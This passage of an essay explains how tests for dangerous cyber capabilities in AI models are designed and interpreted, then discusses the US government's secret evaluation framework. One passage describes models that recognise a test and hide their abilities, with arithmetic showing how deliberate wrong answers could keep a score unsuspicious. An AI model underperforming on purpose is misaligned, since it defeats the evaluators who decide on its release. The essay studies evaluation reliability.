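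| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Of the 750 flagged models, 190 (about 25%) are dangerous, which is hardly more than the 20% we would have assumed without the quiz. Of the 250 unflagged models, 240 (96%) are safe. The quiz therefore provides fairly good evidence that an unflagged model is safe, but only weak evidence that a flagged model is dangerous.

The quiz can change the decision only if releasing a dangerous model is between about 3 and 24 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Below that range, the developer should release even the flagged models, and above it, even the unflagged ones are too risky to release.

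Giving a model more quizzes may not help show whether it is dangerous. If three quizzes made independent errors, a model that all three flagged would have about a 38% chance of being dangerous. But if they all measure the same general knowledge, the second and third add almost no information, and the chance stays near 25%.

A different kind of test adds much more information. Suppose a hands-on test flags 80% of the dangerous models and only 10% of the safe ones, and its errors are independent of the quiz's. Of the 750 models the quiz flagged, the hands-on test would flag 152 dangerous ones and 56 safe ones, so a model flagged by both tests would have a 73% chance of being dangerous.

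A developer could also skip the quiz and give every model the hands-on test. If that test costs $10,000 per model, using the quiz first saves $2.5 million on the 250 unflagged models. But the quiz lets through 10 dangerous models, 8 of which the hands-on test would have caught, so the developer saves about $310,000 for each extra dangerous model released. That isn't worth it if one such model could cause millions of dollars in damage. Screening with a quiz made more sense when hands-on testing was slow and expensive.

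### When a low score stops being reassuring

The quiz can rule models out in the example because it flags 95% of the dangerous ones. If some dangerous models know little but can look things up, the quiz might flag only 75% of all dangerous models. The unflagged group would then contain 50 dangerous models and 240 safe ones, so an unflagged model would have a 17% chance of being dangerous, close to the original 20%. If the quiz flagged only 70% of dangerous models, it would flag dangerous and safe models equally often, and its results would not help the developer tell them apart.

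Letting the model search the web during the quiz would make it more like real use. But most models could then find most of the answers, so the quiz would flag nearly all of them and couldn't rule many out. Today's leading models are already close to this point without a search tool.

Training can also make a model refuse or hold back, even when the developer tests it without safeguards, as xAI did for WMDP. Krishna and colleagues describe Nova 2.0 Lite as focusing on "legitimate assessment rather than pursuing aggressive exploitation" in one web-hacking challenge. If the model could have gone further, an attacker might be able to undo the training that held it back.

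A model may also do worse because it recognises a test. xAI warns that such a model may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, and the Frontier Model Forum lists models that conceal their abilities as an unsolved problem. On its own, a multiple-choice score can reveal only the crudest concealment. A score of 20% on WMDP-Cyber, well below the 25% expected from guessing, would suggest that the model knew many right answers and avoided them. But a model that knows 90% of the answers and deliberately gets half of those wrong would score about 48%, which is less than GPT-4 scored in 2024 and would not look suspicious. Comparing that score with the model's scores in other subjects might reveal the concealment, unless the model held back there too.

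### The US government's classified tests

The US government now has its own process for deciding which models need special treatment. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

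Developers take part voluntarily. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The order refers to a model's capabilities and doesn't mention uplift. That may be reasonable for this decision, because wrongly flagging a model delays its release by up to 30 days, which harms the developer much less than never releasing it would. The government can therefore flag models on weaker evidence than it would need to block them permanently.

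The White House met its 1 August deadline for a voluntary AI testing framework but did not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also withheld the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

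In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's AI evaluation framework. The group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The framework was still not public on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covers.

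Keeping a test secret stops developers from training their models on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scores predict anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they work for the agencies whose tests they would check.

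The NSA could allow some of this checking without publishing any test questions. It could disclose whether it uses quizzes, hacking tasks or simulated networks, how often repeated tests of the same model lead to different decisions, and how well the scores predict what expert attackers achieve with the model.
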